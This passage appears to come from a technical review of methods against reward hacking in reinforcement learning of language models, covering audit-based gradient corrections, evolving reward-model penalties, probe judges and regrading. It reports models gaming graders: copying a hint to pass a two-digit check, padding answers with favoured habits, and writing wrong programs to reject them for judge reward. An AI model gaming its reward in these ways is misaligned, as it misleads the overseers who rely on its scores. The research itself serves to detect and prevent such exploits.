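G, H and N stand for correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. Each s is the gradient of the log of that group's total probability, which is the direction that increases that probability fastest.

The second term is never negative. It grows with q because exploits receive more of the reward when they make up more of the accepted answers. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, the exploit share shrinks.

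In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one answer of each kind, each with its own weight. Exploits then increase relative to correct answers if and only if they are already more common. In simulations with a slightly richer policy, accuracy rose throughout when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%. These figures are not general thresholds, because the outcome also depends on how the gradients align.

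Exploits cannot be detected from the logs alone. Suppose two training runs have the same grader, starting model and random seed, but every accepted answer is correct in one run while some are wrong in the other. If the grader gives the same scores in both, the policy gets the same updates and the logs are identical. An alarm based only on the logs must therefore go off in both runs or in neither.

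Even if we know that some accepted answers are exploits, we can't tell from the logs which ones. The logs would be the same if the correct and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped. Any correction based only on the logs that reduced exploits in one case would therefore reduce correct answers in the other. This is also true of a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its starting model.

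The proof covers only guarantees that hold whatever the true labels are. A monitor can still work on a particular task if the developer knows something about which answers are right. Rerunning the same grader at higher effort also adds information that the original logs don't contain. The new verdicts are useful only if the developer has reason to think they are more accurate than the original ones, so the sorting procedure needs some exploits that people have confirmed.

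### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues add the missing information through audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. The developer uses the audited answers to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of producing an exploit, and then moves the policy's weights against it.

This simple version, called raw audit correction, has the same effect as deducting points from exploits. It can also suppress correct answers, because the policy uses the same weights to produce both. Projected audit correction therefore removes the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate. At each step it adds

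−λ [h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g]

to the ordinary update, where λ sets the strength. To a first approximation, this leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or exploits, so any reduction in exploits from the correction becomes an equal gain in correct answers.

In this invented example, a policy has two weights. The gradient is (3, 1) for the probability of a correct answer and (1, 3) for the probability of an exploit, so g is (4, 4). The table gives the resulting rates of change in arbitrary units, with λ chosen so that both corrections reduce exploits equally fast.

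| Update | Correct answers | Exploits | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +16 | +16 | +32 |
| Raw correction, λ = 2 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Projected correction, λ = 10 | +36 | −4 | +32 |

The projected correction has to outweigh the push towards exploits from ordinary training, which in this example requires λ to be greater than 8. If h pointed in exactly the same direction as g, the projection would remove all of h, and no value of λ would work.

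The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy might produce and that training follows exact gradients in very small steps. If the correction stays strong enough throughout, the exploit share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q₀ + (D / 4λκ) (1 − e^(−λκt))

where q₀ is the initial share, D is the greatest pressure towards exploits from ordinary training, and κ is the least strength of the correction relative to the exploit share. With D = 0.8 and λκ = 2, this limit approaches 10%. Audits of only some answers can be enough if the correction they produce still reduces exploits overall.

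The team tested the method on a 500-million-parameter language model. Each prompt gave rules for turning six digits into twelve, but the grader checked only the last two digits. The prompt also included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it earned full reward. The policy trained with GRPO for 20 rounds and wrote 320 answers in total. The results are averages over five random seeds.

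| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 labels per run. After five rounds of full auditing, accuracy was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the raw correction, but the projection had no advantage by the end. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having correct labels for the policy's current answers, which is also the argument for refreshing the grader.

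The test conditions favoured audits because every label was correct and the prompts offered one obvious exploit. Each correction was also at least as large as the ordinary update it modified. Moya and colleagues didn't retrain a grader on the same 72 labels, so it is unclear whether the labels are better used to correct the policy directly or to retrain a grader.

### A slow judge that guides a fast grader

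A developer can combine the two approaches by having a slow, capable model examine a few answers and using its findings to improve a grader that uses less compute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. Its method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training.

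Every five steps, Dynalize has a large language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and look for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. The large model can propose one new penalty each time, and only if it finds the habit in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the current list of penalties and deducts 0.5 points for each one that applies. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. The large model runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it.

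Baldo and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories, and tracked its quality with a separate benchmark for each.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline in quality but did not stop it. The large model read about 1,280 answers in each run, while the small judge checked about 102,400.

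The team also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. This did not prevent exploitation, and training with penalties still gave better results than training on the retrained reward model alone. Explicit penalties may work better because they apply directly to each habit, whereas a retrained reward model has to learn the habit from examples. A developer with a list of known exploits could try adding criteria for them before retraining the reward model.

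Xie and colleagues used a slow judge, GPT-4o, to label training data for a small probe. On fixed science answers, their 1.7-billion-parameter model's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.443 when it wrote its own verdicts and 0.835 when it used the probe, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a separate set of general questions, a human auditor agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria by weight. Most of the disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, so a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels may be least reliable when judging those qualities.

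### Longer thinking on selected answers

Training reinforces the highest-scoring answers most, so it makes sense to use extra thinking to grade them. If Liu and colleagues' high-effort judge had graded only the best of every eight answers, it would have generated an eighth as many thinking tokens, or about 1.2 billion per run. A grader that uses less compute would still have had to score all eight first.

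Regrading only the top answer can fail when an exploit is common. If five answers in a group use the same exploit and the second grader catches it in the top one, the other four keep their high scores. A developer could regrade the whole group whenever the top answer fails. The two graders' scores also need a common scale, or a stricter second grader would penalise the top answer just because it was selected for regrading.

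The closest existing method is CARE, from Li and colleagues. It uses its extra check of the top answer to rewrite the rubric, so its results don't show how well regrading would work.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a related method in which a reward model passes the cases it is unsure about to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Choosing cases this way worked better than sending the same number at random. The method would miss any exploit that the reward model confidently overrates, so a developer worried about exploitation should also send some high-scoring answers. The paper also suggests sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators, whose labels could help retrain the reward model.

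### Periodically retraining a reasoning judge

The most direct way to combine the two responses would be to give a reasoning judge new labels every few hundred steps, but there is little evidence for it. The closest experiment is *V1* (2026), which trained one model to write programs and to compare its own solutions at the same time. Its training as a judge always used current answers, labeled by whether each program was correct. The model wrote better programs than one trained only to write them.

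The experiment also showed that a model trained to both write and judge programs could earn easy reward as a judge by writing obviously wrong programs and then rejecting them. Using separate models for the judge and the policy would remove this incentive. *V1* had reliable labels for correctness, so it doesn't show whether retraining would protect a judge of essays or advice.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests updating more directly, though with a simple learned grader and a search algorithm in place of a policy. On 40 programming tasks, the algorithm searched for 250 steps for programs that the grader would overrate. With a fixed grader, true quality levelled off at 0.178. When the grader was updated with the real outcomes after each round, quality reached 0.297 and was still rising. With an exact grader, it reached 0.869, so updating closed less than a fifth of the gap between the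 fixed and exact graders.

### The missing head-to-head test

Five searches of arXiv found no experiment from 2026 that compares retraining a grader with giving it more thinking time at an equal budget. They also found no test of giving a grader more thinking time on only the top-scoring answers, or of periodically retraining a separate reasoning judge during policy training. The searches did not cover the wider web, so they may have missed some work.

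A developer could run a small comparison within a training job. Two copies of the policy would start from a checkpoint saved before the reference score peaked, and one would train with a refreshed grader and the other with a grader that thinks longer, under the conditions for a fair comparison. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' runs, 200 steps on 64 GPUs would take about 20 hours, or 1,280 GPU-hours per copy. Together, the two copies would use a third of the compute of a full 1,200-step run, not counting any labelling or retraining. The result would apply to the developer's own grader and prompts, but with one run of each kind, only a large difference would be convincing.
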